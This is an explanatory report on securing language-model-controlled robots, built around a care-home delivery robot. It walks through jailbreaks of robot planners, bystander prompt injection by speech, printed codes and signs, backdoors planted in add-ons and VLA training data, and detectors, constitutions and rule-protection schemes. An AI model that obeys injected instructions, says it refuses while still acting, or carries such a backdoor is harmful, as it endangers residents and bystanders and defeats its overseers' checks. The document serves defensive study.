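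Two methods simpler than RoboPAIR, with no automated search, succeeded in 30 to 35 of the 35 attempts on every system. The refusals that stopped most direct requests were evidently very shallow. Those models are old, but GPT-6 Astra's results in RoboHarm suggest that the problem remains.

Part of the difficulty is that harm often depends on the situation rather than the words. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A chatbot can refuse bomb recipes without knowing who is in the room, but "take this cup to Room 4" could be kind or dangerous depending on what is in the cup. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RoboPAIR work, concludes that robots need several layers of safeguards that take context into account.

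#### A refusal that didn't stop the robot

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadRobot*, studied an attacker with even less access, who could speak to the robot as any user might but knew nothing about the model inside. They found that a language model could refuse a harmful request in words and still issue the action. In one exchange, GPT-3.5's reply contained an apology for the user and the requested movement for the robot.

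Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap in training. Developers have taught these models to refuse in conversation, but the same caution doesn't carry over reliably to code and function calls. Their definition of a safe system makes the consequence clear. Let S_L be 1 if the words are safe and 0 if they aren't, and let S_A be the same for the action. The system is safe only if

S_L × S_A = 1

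If a robot politely refuses a request but makes a harmful movement anyway, it scores 1 for the refusal and 0 for the movement, and 1 × 0 = 0. An assessor who reads only the conversation log would conclude that the safeguards worked. The home should also ask its supplier for a log of function calls and check what the robot was about to do each time it said no.

They also found a failure that better refusals wouldn't fix. A model may refuse a request that names the harm but agree to the same movements when the request doesn't mention it, because the model doesn't work out what those movements will cause. For example, the care-home robot will probably refuse to poison a resident, but it may bring her a poisoned cup if the request mentions only the cup.

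#### The 2026 Black Hat demonstration

At the August 2026 briefings of Black Hat, a computer-security conference, held on the 5th and 6th, a team called BT6 showed attacks on a Unitree Go2, the model of robot dog that Robey and colleagues had tested two years earlier. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* ("A hack? No, they just talked, and a Unitree robot dog attacked a person"), reports that BT6 connected the robot to two recent Google models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and used only the robot's own camera and microphone. The team stole no passwords and did not change the firmware, the software built into the robot.

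In the RoboPAIR tests, the robot's user made the harmful request, but a bystander could carry out the attacks in BT6's demonstration. BT6 made the robot behave more aggressively with nearby speech that its microphone picked up, then changed its behaviour again with a printed code in front of the camera. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes the same weakness for signs and posters. In practice, the distinction between users and bystanders therefore depends on whether the robot can tell whose words it should obey.

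BT6 sorted the failures into three classes. An outside instruction can make the robot move against its task or safety rules, replace the operator as the source of commands, or lead the robot to ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands. The last class is a particular problem in a care home, because if a nurse's shout of "stop" has to pass through the same language model, an attacker might already have weakened its effect.

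Antipov gives no success rates, so although the demonstration is good evidence that these attacks are possible with recent models, we can learn little from it about how reliable they are. BT6 also reported a skill in the Go2's firmware named "attack_people" and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. Robey and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that the Go2's language model could switch off obstacle avoidance, after which the robot would walk into whatever was in its way. A buyer should therefore get the full list of skills the language model can call, and ask why each is there.

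### From an accepted request to physical harm

Acceptance is only the first of the three conditions that a jailbreak has to meet in a robot. Together they give the chance of harm from one request:

P(harm) = P(accept) × P(plan works, if accepted) × P(robot can do it, if the plan works)

Suppose visitors make 100 requests for pills that they shouldn't have. The language model accepts 60 and writes a workable plan for 30, and the robot carries out 12. Counting only acceptances would give an attack success rate of 60%, five times the rate of actual deliveries. These numbers are invented, but Liu and colleagues list several ordinary reasons for such a gap. The arm may not reach far enough, the robot may lack a skill, a collision limit may stop it, or a door that needs to be open for the plan to work may be shut.

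On the Jackal, the older chatbot attack succeeded in only five of 35 attempts, all at the same task, covert surveillance. Robey and colleagues attributed the failures to plans that misused the robot's functions. RoboPAIR took those functions into account and succeeded every time. So the later conditions protect a robot from someone who knows nothing about it, but much of that protection disappears once the attacker learns what the robot can do.

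Robots also don't need unusual skills to do harm. Robey and colleagues could build every harmful task in their Go2 test from the robot's existing functions, such as walking, lying down and taking a picture. The care-home robot can deliver the wrong pills using only its three skills. A lock on the trolley lowers the third probability, so it helps even if the visitor knows every function in the software.

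A VLA may have no separate plan that could turn out to be incoherent. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey from April 2026, describes experiments in which text attacks could produce any action within the range of commonly used VLAs, often with effects that lasted many steps. For these attacks, the main remaining obstacle is whether the body can complete the movement.

The three conditions describe attacks that come in as requests, so they don't help much in judging the danger from a false map or from commands sent directly to the wheels.

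### The list for the care-home robot

The home's threat model below assumes that the robot listens to anyone who speaks to it, that managers edit its rules through a password-protected web page, and that robots in the same building exchange messages about which corridors are clear.

| Who | Access | First boundary | What they could change | Harm to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, nurse or visitor making a request | Black-box | User instructions | The current goal | A resident gets the wrong pills |
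| Manager, or someone with a manager's password | Gray-box, plus the right to edit rules | Context, where the standing rules sit | Values, for every later errand | The robot hands medicine to anyone who asks |
| Bystander in the corridor | Black-box, and close by | Readable surroundings or sensors | The current goal, or beliefs | The robot leaves with a walking frame that someone needs |
| Supplier of the model | White-box | Models, data and suppliers | Values, perhaps through a backdoor | All 200 robots share the same hidden fault |
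| Network intruder | System-level | Networks and cloud services | Potentially anything, including wheel commands | Collisions, or a blocked fire exit |
| Another robot that someone has taken over | System-level, through its messages | Other robots | Beliefs about the building | The robot drives into a crowded corridor |

The owner's row is the hardest to place because Liu and colleagues have no separate surface for standing rules. These rules fit best under context, since the model receives them as text alongside the current request. A manager is also entitled to change them, and the software can't distinguish an honest manager from one who wants the robot to keep residents in their rooms, or from a cleaner who found the password on a note.

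The home shouldn't rank the rows by how sophisticated the attack is. Visitors come every day and need no technical knowledge, but a bad request usually affects only one errand. A supplier is much less likely to cause trouble, but could affect every robot at once. A blank is easy to mistake for a no, so if the home doesn't know whether its robots exchange messages, it should write "unknown" in that row and ask the manufacturer.

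One person can also appear in several rows. A visitor in the lounge can ask the robot for something, leave a printed notice on the table, and, if the robot has a flaw like Unitree's, take it over by Bluetooth.

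## Fix the values and decide who may change them

The care-home robot's developers could train its rule about medicine into the language model, write it into the standing instructions, program it as ordinary code, or put it in a separate module that checks the language model's decisions. Their choice determines who can change the rule afterwards, and how much work it takes to correct the rule if it turns out to be bad.

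### Four places to keep a rule

| Where the rule sits | Who can still alter it | What a correction costs | How tampering would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The developer, or anyone who can retrain or replace the model | More training, then a full round of tests | A file comparison reveals that the weights changed, but only tests reveal what changed in the behaviour |
| Constitution in the instructions | Anyone who can edit the instructions | A few minutes of typing, then tests | Anyone can read the text or compare it with an approved copy |
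| Hard-coded rule | The manufacturer, or anyone who can install software | An engineer's time and a software update | A comparison with the approved code |
| Separate protected module | Whoever controls access to the module | The cost of editing its rules, plus getting access | The module's own log and a comparison with approved rules |

A value in the weights is present on every request, even if someone deletes the standing instructions. But nobody can read it, and its effect may depend on the task and the set-up. GPT-6 Astra refused almost nothing in RoboHarm. But when *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models four of RoboHarm's instructions, Astra was one of four models that refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object.

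A household that rents its robot's model over the internet can't retrain it, but the provider can withdraw it. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reports that Google scheduled the planner Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 to shut down on 31 August 2026, a month after the release of ER 2. Any robot that depended on the old model would have acquired new trained values by a date its owner didn't choose.

Hard-coded rules, by contrast, can't be changed through conversation. A visitor can't remove a motor controller's speed limit by talking to the robot. But code can only test conditions that the robot can measure, so "hand medicine only to nurses" becomes something like "release the cup only if a nurse's badge is within a metre". That version is easy to check, but it fails if a resident picks up a lost badge. Flaws in the surrounding code can also make it fail.

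### Training that builds in a limit

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Developers can subtract a fixed penalty for harm, but the model may still learn to cause harm when the reward exceeds the penalty. For example, if a robot gains 3 points for the time it saves by barging past a resident and loses 2 for bumping into them, training will strengthen barging.

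Constrained learning sets a limit on harm instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the total reward for a task, C is the total safety cost, such as the number of bumps, and d is the highest average cost the developers will accept. A common way to enforce the limit is to raise the penalty while the robot's average cost is above d and lower it when the cost is below d. The penalty for a bump therefore rises from 2 until barging no longer increases the robot's reward after penalties. SafeVLA, a method that *EmbodiSafety* (2026) cites among earlier work, applies constrained learning to VLAs, which may not produce a plan that can be checked.

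But the limit applies to an average, so if d is 0.01 bumps per errand, 10,000 errands can include 100 bumps without exceeding it. Training also counts only the harms the developers thought to score. Once training ends, nothing in the model compares C with d, so a new kind of errand or a deliberate attack could push C well above d.

Training can also teach a model to apply rules that it receives later. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues did this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) with a Google planning model and just 200 images, each paired with a physical constraint such as a limit on what the arms can lift. The model first learned to list every object in the image and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. Reinforcement learning then penalised any answer that pointed to a forbidden object. The trained model broke the constraints less often than all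 the major models they compared it with, and its pointing was about as accurate as before. This looks like a good arrangement for a care home, because the habit of checking is in the weights and the rules stay in text that a manager can read.

An owner with access to the weights could presumably train in the other direction with a similarly small dataset. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of training, typically on fewer than 200 examples. That adaptation concerned movement rather than values, and Google DeepMind restricts the model to selected testers (*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026). Open models, whose weights anyone can download, have no such restriction. The owner may not need to retrain the model at all. Replacing it with a less cautious one removes every value that the first developer trained in, and the new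 model may follow the standing instructions less well.

### Writing a constitution from imagined accidents

As late as 2009, roboticists explained that they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. Language models can take rules written in English into account, so a developer can now put a constitution in front of every request. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examines how to write a constitution that covers the unusual situations a robot meets in homes and offices.

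They started with ordinary images recorded by mobile robots and by people wearing head cameras. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that also processes images, to propose a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator to make the change. They then used Gemini to generate several contexts for each new picture, since grasping a chainsaw may be appropriate for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler. For each context, Gemini generated good, bad and neutral instructions, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones, such as a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

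They also used 338,265 injury cases that US hospitals reported in 2023. Gemini retold cases from the point of view of the injured person or someone nearby, and wrote actions that would make the injury more or less likely. Injury reports could supply rules as images did, but the robot constitutions in the experiments used only rules from images. Those constitutions still helped with the injury questions. One with six rules raised Gemini's agreement with people from 89.7% to 94.7%.

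Collected rules repeat and contradict each other, so they need merging. Sermanet and colleagues tried picking rules at random and, separately, having a model summarise them by theme. They preferred going through the list and adding a rule to the constitution only if it wasn't already covered and created no ethical conflict.

In the last step, amending, a model invents a case in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human, which might stop a surgical robot from performing a life-saving operation. The amended rule tells the robot to minimise harm instead. Rules become longer and more general over repeated rounds. One 32-rule constitution grew from about 3,000 characters to 67,000 in ten rounds.

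People still have to edit the result. One generated rule was to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. The care-home robot could hardly make a delivery under that rule, although Sermanet and colleagues point out that some healthcare sites might want it. In a live demonstration, their checker also flagged someone for cutting a banana, on the grounds that bananas are fragile.

The ASIMOV benchmark, built to compare constitutions, combines the image scenes, the injury cases and a set of ethical dilemmas, some taken from science fiction. The model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and the alignment rate is the share of its judgements that match people's. Guessing scores about 50%. The set for comparing constitutions has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them.

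### Inverting the model's sense of good and bad

The best-known result from this work is an alignment rate of 84.3%, the average of two tests. The second test is more relevant to tampering. In it, Sermanet and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Pro to treat good as bad and bad as good, much as the minus sign reversed the Nao's scores, but to keep obeying its constitution if it had one. Any remaining agreement with people should then come mainly from the written rules.

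| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Inverted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| One line leaving the decision to the model | 63 | 76.1% | 29.9% | 53.0% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 merged robot rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
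| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 merged rules from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 merged robot rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The winning constitution is only 4.1 points better than no constitution in normal use, but 47.3 points better after the inversion. Amending the 32 robot rules raised their average from 68.7% to 80.6%, and this also helped more in the inverted test (16.2 points) than in the normal one (7.6).

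Part of the constitution's advantage comes from a change in the question. Without a constitution, the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which is the judgement the inversion attacks, whereas with one it had to say whether the instruction broke the rules. Even so, the inversion was incomplete, because a model that agrees with people 83.6% of the time would score 16.4% if it reversed every answer, and Gemini scored 33.6%.

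Short constitutions lost the most. "Act as a good person would" is excellent advice for a well-behaved model, but a model with inverted values will interpret "good" as its opposite. Sermanet and colleagues contrast this with a rule not to leave a fenced area, which a model can follow without judging what is good. In the care home, "be kind to residents" would fail for the same reason as "act as a good person would", but "never stop within a metre of a doorway" would still work.

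They describe the link between length and resistance as loose, and the table supports that. Asimov's Three Laws, only 370 characters long, did better under inversion than the 32 unamended robot rules, and ten rounds of amendment made the laws worse. Merging didn't always help, since 128 randomly picked robot rules averaged 77.9%, against 74.5% for 128 merged ones. The 84.3% score is the highest among 339 constitutions tested on the same questions, so some of its lead may be luck.

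A greater weakness of the test is that the inverted model was told to keep obeying its constitution. An attacker who retrained the model or gained access to its instructions would have no reason to keep that instruction. The result therefore shows that specific rules can make up for bad judgement in a model that still follows rules, but a household can't assume that a hostile model will follow them.

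Long constitutions are also expensive to use. The winning one takes up about 75,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. Tokens are the units in which models read text and providers charge for it. At the $2 per million tokens that Utomo gives for ER 2, reading the constitution costs 15 cents per decision, or more than $100 an hour for a robot that decides every five seconds. Caching the text would cut this to about a tenth, but no manager will proofread 300,000 characters. A 32-rule constitution of 12,545 characters averaged 82.3% and seems a much better choice.

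### Newer tests and current robots

The first ASIMOV benchmark tested how models judge instructions. ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal and colleagues released in September 2025, also tests whether models obey a robot's own limits and spot danger in video. On written scenarios, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic recognised the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. But when they had to apply a written constraint to a picture, for example by pointing only to objects that the gripper could safely hold, violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. A model that can read and explain a rule may still break it when it has to work out which object the rule applies to.

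Scores have risen sharply since. Hansen and Xu describe two safety tests for ER 2, one on following physical constraints and one on noticing people nearby. Utomo gives the scores from Google DeepMind's launch chart:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
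| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 was a specialised robotics model only a few months old, and it did far worse than two general-purpose models, so the word "robotics" isn't a reliable sign of safety. Even at 93%, if the care-home robot came close to people 200 times a day and relied on this ability alone, there would be 14 misses a day. Google DeepMind doesn't suggest relying on it alone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* explains that the company's earlier 1.5 models should stop when people come near, but that this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

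With ER 2, Google DeepMind also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure. These habits are useful, but *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that such a test can't determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a benchmark doesn't include the list of nurses at this care home.

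Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A home that used ER 2 to hand out medicine would be breaking the terms even if nobody attacked the robot.

### The safety brain

Sermanet and colleagues think a constitution is enough only if the system around it is secure. They propose a "safety brain", a guarded and physically independent module between the robot's main model and its motors. The main model would talk to people and make plans. The safety brain would check each instruction for the body, each reply to the user, and each command from a remote operator against its own constitution, and block any that broke a rule.

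They tested only one part of the design, a second model that checks commands, and did not build the rest. The test used seven driving situations from the RoboPAIR work and assumed that the attacker had already made the main model issue a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. The second model caught five of the seven commands without a constitution or any special prompting, and all seven with some constitutions.

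Seven commands is a small test. A checker that catches only two-thirds of dangerous commands would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. The test also included only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have had a perfect score. The banana example suggests that false alarms are a real problem. In the care home, staff would soon try to turn off a module that blocked one delivery in five.

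The second model also needs facts it can trust. Sermanet and colleagues left out RoboPAIR's text-only robots because no constitution can help if the "cake" on the robot's back is a bomb and the second model has no way to find out. An attacker might also compromise the second model, but they argue that this would be harder because its instructions never change and it can treat the text it checks purely as material to judge. RoboGuard, a guardrail that other researchers have built, protects its rule-reading model similarly.

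### Should the robot check its rules with a server?

Vanderelst and Winfield considered using a secure server to disable any robot whose rules failed a check, but they doubted that it would stop determined hackers or unethical designers. Sermanet and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for constitutions, based on a hash, which is a short code computed from a text. Changing a single character of the text produces a different hash, so a robot can detect changes by comparing its constitution's hash with that of the official version.

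A hash check would catch a corrupted file, or a cleaner who found the manager's password and deleted the medicine rule from the robot. But an attacker who controls the software that reports the hash can make it send the correct one while the robot runs on different rules, so protected hardware has to compute the hash. A matching hash also shows only that the constitution is unchanged. Someone could still have replaced the model that reads it or changed the map to show the dining room as empty.

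The server also creates risks. Whoever takes it over can approve bad rules for all 200 robots at once. If a failed check disables a robot, anyone who can jam the Wi-Fi can freeze it, perhaps in front of a fire exit.

The manufacturer can digitally sign each approved set of rules with a secret key, and the robot can check the signature without a network, using a public key stored in protected hardware. The rules should also carry a version number, or an attacker could reinstall an old set that was validly signed but had a known flaw. If the check fails, the robot should refuse new errands, move out of the way under its simple control software, and call for staff.

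Signing the rules doesn't resolve Vanderelst and Winfield's doubt about designers. A signature proves who approved the rules, so it can't protect residents from a manufacturer that approves bad ones. It also can't stop an owner who replaces the protected hardware along with the model. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that the law, rather than engineering, has to stop both.

### Values nobody can change, or values someone can correct

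If an attacker can exploit every way of changing a robot's rules, one defense is to make the rules impossible to change. A robot with permanent values would not change them for someone with a stolen password, or for a manager who wanted residents kept in their rooms. Passwords alone can't stop such a manager, who may have a valid one.

Values that can't be changed have to be right the first time. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a perfect constitution can't exist, because nobody can foresee every case. A factory may want robots to freeze when people come near, but a hospital needs them to work close to patients. If the door-handle rule had been permanent, the robot would have been useless from its first day. A worse mistake might go unnoticed for months and then hurt someone, and staff could only switch the robot off.

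Permanence is also hard to achieve. The owner of an open model can retrain it, and someone with physical access can replace a chip. A supposedly permanent rule may therefore stop honest people from changing it but not determined attackers. For most rules, allowing corrections is worth the risk. The exceptions are simple physical limits, where the right answer rarely changes and being too cautious does little harm. A top speed of 1 metre per second is a good candidate for a permanent limit.

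Allowing corrections means deciding whose corrections count. Developers and customers can disagree even when neither is an attacker. Anthropic sought assurances from the US government that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation.

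The developer saw this power as a safeguard, while the customer saw it as a vulnerability. A care home has a smaller version of the problem. It wants the manufacturer to fix dangerous faults quickly, but it doesn't want the manufacturer to stop the robot from answering call bells without warning. The contract should therefore state which rules the manufacturer can change remotely, how much notice it must give, and whether the home can refuse.

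### What the care home should do

The home should make most of its robot's values correctable, and make a rule harder to change the more harm a bad change could do.

| Rule | Where it sits | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below 1 metre per second; stop on contact | Motor controller | The manufacturer's engineer, on site |
| Never stop within a metre of a doorway | Separate module | The manufacturer and the home, both signing |
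| Hand medicine only to nurses | Separate module, backed by the trolley lock | The head nurse and a manager, after a day's delay |
| Stay out of the bedroom corridor at night | Constitution | Any manager |
| Don't enter Room 4 before ten | Constitution | The resident, through a member of staff |

Nobody should be able to change these rules by talking to the robot, and the language model should have no permission to edit them. A resident's request for a change goes through a person because the robot may not be able to tell her voice from a visitor's. The separate module should hold only a few rules, written in terms of positions, badges and objects, so that a manager can read them all in a minute and a model with bad judgement has little room to reinterpret them.

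Tightening a rule should be easier than loosening it. Any nurse should be able to suspend deliveries without waiting a day for a second signature. But a suspension can also hurt people, such as a resident waiting for her walking frame, so it should alert the other staff and expire at the end of the shift unless someone renews it.

The home should also choose a fixed version of the language model, if its supplier offers one. Before a replacement model works near residents, someone should give it the same permitted and forbidden requests as the old one and compare the results. The home's own technicians should not be allowed to retrain the model on site.

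None of this protects residents if two dishonest managers sign a bad rule. Each change should therefore go into a log that managers can't erase, with a copy held outside the home, where an inspector or a resident's family can ask to see it.

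## Check models and training data for hidden behaviour

Signed rules and a change log protect the care-home robot's values after delivery, but they don't protect against a language model whose goals were altered before it arrived.

A model learns from examples, so anyone who can slip examples into its training can slip in behaviour. In a planner with a backdoor, most examples pair an ordinary request with an ordinary plan, and a few pair a request containing a chosen signal with a plan the attacker wants. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, write the attacker's aim as three conditions:

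f†(x) ≈ f₀(x) for ordinary inputs x

f†(x′) = y* for inputs x′ that contain the signal

fᵤ(x′) = y* for the same inputs, after the buyer has trained the model further on clean data

Here f₀ is the clean model, f† is the altered model, fᵤ is the altered model after the buyer's training, and y* is the action the attacker has chosen. Tests on ordinary tasks check only the first condition, which a well-made backdoor is designed to meet, so Liu and colleagues conclude that success on them doesn't establish that a model is trustworthy. Trying signals at random is also impractical. If the signal is a pair of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 900 million possible pairs, and trying them all at one per second would take 28 years.

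### Where attackers plant a backdoor, and what activates it

An attacker can plant a backdoor in the training data, in a downloaded model, or in add-on parameters, a small file of numbers that adapts a general model to a particular job. The trigger that later activates it could be a word in a request, an object in view, or a state of the robot, such as the position of its arm. The attacker may never come near the care home, and a resident could unknowingly activate the backdoor by leaving the trigger object on a table.

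Planting a hidden behaviour may take very little data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that takes over a VLA's whole sequence of movements by altering only 1% of the training demonstrations. Developers sometimes adapt a VLA to a new robot with about 200 demonstrations, and 1% of those would be two.

### A clean language model with a compromised add-on

Many robots can share one large language model on a central server. A developer can adapt the model to kitchens or care homes without changing it, by training a small add-on that each robot sends with its requests. In the Binghamton University study *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only the add-on is compromised. Their attacker either supplies the add-on's training data or has access to the service that trains it, but can't alter the central model or the robot's hardware.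 The attack also requires someone to get one of the attacker's chosen words into a request once the robot is at work.

They tested this on seven open language models, with two activating words for each. When either word was present, the plans contained on average 97.3% to 100% of the attacker's steps. On requests without the words, the models scored 99.4% to 100% for keeping harmful steps out of their plans. An audit of the central model would have found nothing, because that model was unchanged. The add-on serves a similar purpose to standing instructions, but it consists of numbers, so a manager can't check it by reading it.

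Al Nahian and colleagues also ran ordinary plans from five of the models in a household simulator. For all five, the average success rate was slightly higher with the compromised add-on than with a clean one (70.7% compared with 68.8% for Llama-2-7B). Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. With the compromised add-on, Llama-2-7B's success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A buyer who compared the two versions task by task would notice these changes, but might reasonably attribute them to ordinary retraining.

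The attack rates are for written plans. The team also staged a demonstration with a real robot arm on a wheeled base, using a toy knife and a toy hand. It shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but the team gives no success rate for it.

*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) measured how a backdoor affected a robot's actual movement. In the scenario it tests, an attacker publishes a compromised add-on and a developer downloads it for a small wheeled robot. The attack succeeded 83% of the time on average in simulation and on the real robot, which still handled more than 93% of ordinary commands correctly. A backdoor in the format of the robot's commands reliably turned into movement, but one in the model's written reasoning did not, which is another reason to read the function calls as well as the text.

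### When there is no plan to read

A planner with a backdoor still writes down its plan, which a tool such as PROTEA can check. A vision-language-action (VLA) model may not produce a plan, so an observer sees only the robot's arm dropping a cup or reaching for the wrong object, which also happens by accident.

Buyers usually train a downloaded VLA further on their own demonstrations, which can weaken a backdoor but doesn't always remove it. After further training on clean data, an earlier attack, BadVLA, had an average success rate of 31.7% on the OpenVLA model in simulation. INFUSE, a backdoor built by Zhou and colleagues, still succeeded 95.3% of the time. Further training leaves parts of a model almost unchanged, and a backdoor in those parts can survive it.

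INFUSE scored 79.8% on a real arm, but that number needs some care. The formula behind it measures lost task success:

attack success = (1 − S′/S′₀) × (S/S₀)

S and S₀ are the success rates of the altered and clean models without the signal, and S′ and S′₀ are their rates with it. When the task was to knock an object over, the altered model succeeded 44% of the time without the signal and 8% with it, compared with 46% and 45% for the clean model. That gives (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or about 79%. When the task was to put an object in a box, success fell from 18% to 2%, which counts as 88.9% even though the arm usually failed without the signal too. The real-arm result is good evidence that the backdoor survived, but weaker evidence of how much harm it would do in a robot that works well.

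The signal doesn't have to be visible. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a robot arm's starting position as the signal. The attacker they assumed could alter a tenth of the training data without knowing anything about the model, and could later set the starting position, as a maintenance technician might. Across five models and five tasks on a real arm, the robot failed between 89.5% and 98.3% of the time from that position. Models without the backdoor failed at most about 20% of the time. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time when the camera images were compressed to half quality, because the signal wasn't in the images.

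### The buyer's checks, in order

The buyer should start by checking provenance, the record of where each model, add-on and dataset came from and who could have altered it on the way. This includes recordings of people demonstrating tasks, which may come from contractors. Liu and colleagues recommend checking provenance and file integrity but don't report how many backdoors this would catch. These checks should come first because they are inexpensive and work even if the buyer doesn't know what signal triggers a backdoor.

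The manufacturer can sign model files in the same way as the robot's rules, and the signature has to cover the add-on as well as the central model. Signing won't help if the model was poisoned beforehand, since a developer who doesn't know the training data was bad will still sign it.

The third check is to compare the model with a clean version, which sometimes reveals a backdoor that nobody has activated. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with a real arm in which a clean VLA put all the strawberries in a bowl in 26 of 30 attempts, while a poisoned one did so in 17 of 30 with no signal present. The gap was smaller for stacking blocks, where the clean model succeeded 30 times and the poisoned one 28.

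Comparing the model files themselves is less informative, because honest training also changes a model's parameters. One repair method finds the parts of a model that differ most from a clean copy and resets them. Zhou and colleagues found that resetting a fifth of the parts only reduced INFUSE's success rate from 95.3% to 90.4%. Fu and colleagues got a better average with the same method, 60.1%, but their results ranged from 20.9% on one set of tasks to 98.9% on another, which is too much variation for the method to be reliable.

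The buyer should then search for activating signals. This may be more feasible than the 28-year estimate suggests, because unrelated words can also set off a backdoor. Al Nahian and colleagues built models with ten activating words each, then added other words to the requests. When they had picked the activating words by hand, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With more carefully chosen activating words, the rate was 2.5%. If these accidental activations were independent, 100 tests with different unusual words would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) of exposing even a backdoor with carefully chosen activating words. That estimate is optimistic, because accidental activations may cluster around a few words and may be rarer in a model with only one activating word. Still, testing 100 requests takes little effort. Objects and arm positions take longer to test because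 someone has to set up each scene.

Finally, the buyer should repeat the checks after every update, even one that only adds training on recordings from the home. Training on clean data may not remove an old backdoor, and the new recordings could introduce another.

### What detectors catch and miss

Some defences look for a backdoor while the robot is working. Fu and colleagues' TrustVLA first records patterns in the VLA's internal calculations during clean runs. If a new camera image produces an abnormal score, the software covers small patches of the image one at a time until covering one returns the score to normal. It then paints over that patch and lets the VLA continue.

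In simulation, TrustVLA detected BadVLA's signal in 1,989 of 2,000 runs and INFUSE's in all 2,000, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. It reduced average attack success from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE. On the real arm, the signal had cut task success to one in 30 attempts on both tasks, and TrustVLA raised it to 15 in 30 with the strawberries and 24 in 30 with the blocks. On clean images, it added at most about 21 milliseconds to a decision that took roughly 105, so speed shouldn't prevent its use.

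These attacks suited the method, because their signals occupied a small patch of the image and disrupted the task. *TMT* (2026) introduces another detector, also called TMT, which looks for unusual changes as information passes through the VLA's layers. The paper compares it with TrustVLA on tasks that neither detector had seen during set-up:

| What the backdoor does | TrustVLA detects | TrustVLA false alarms | TMT detects | TMT false alarms |
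|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the task (simulation) | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Pursues a different goal (simulation) | 18% | 50.9% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| Opens the gripper (simulation) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Pursues a different goal (real arm) | 0% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |

TMT's developers ran this comparison and adapted TrustVLA for it themselves, so TrustVLA might do better in a neutral test. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a robot that competently pursues the wrong goal makes the same sort of movements as one pursuing the right goal, and a detector that looks for disruption will find little. The second row matters most for anyone worried about altered goals.

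At TMT's false-alarm rate of 8.6%, a robot that ran 100 errands a day would stop for no reason about nine times. When TMT caught the gripper attack, it raised the alarm nearly six decisions late on average, by which time the cup could be on the floor. On unfamiliar tasks, most of its detections of that attack came from a component that developers can't fully set up until after a first confirmed incident. Both detectors also need access to the model's internal calculations, which customers who rent a model over the internet don't normally have.

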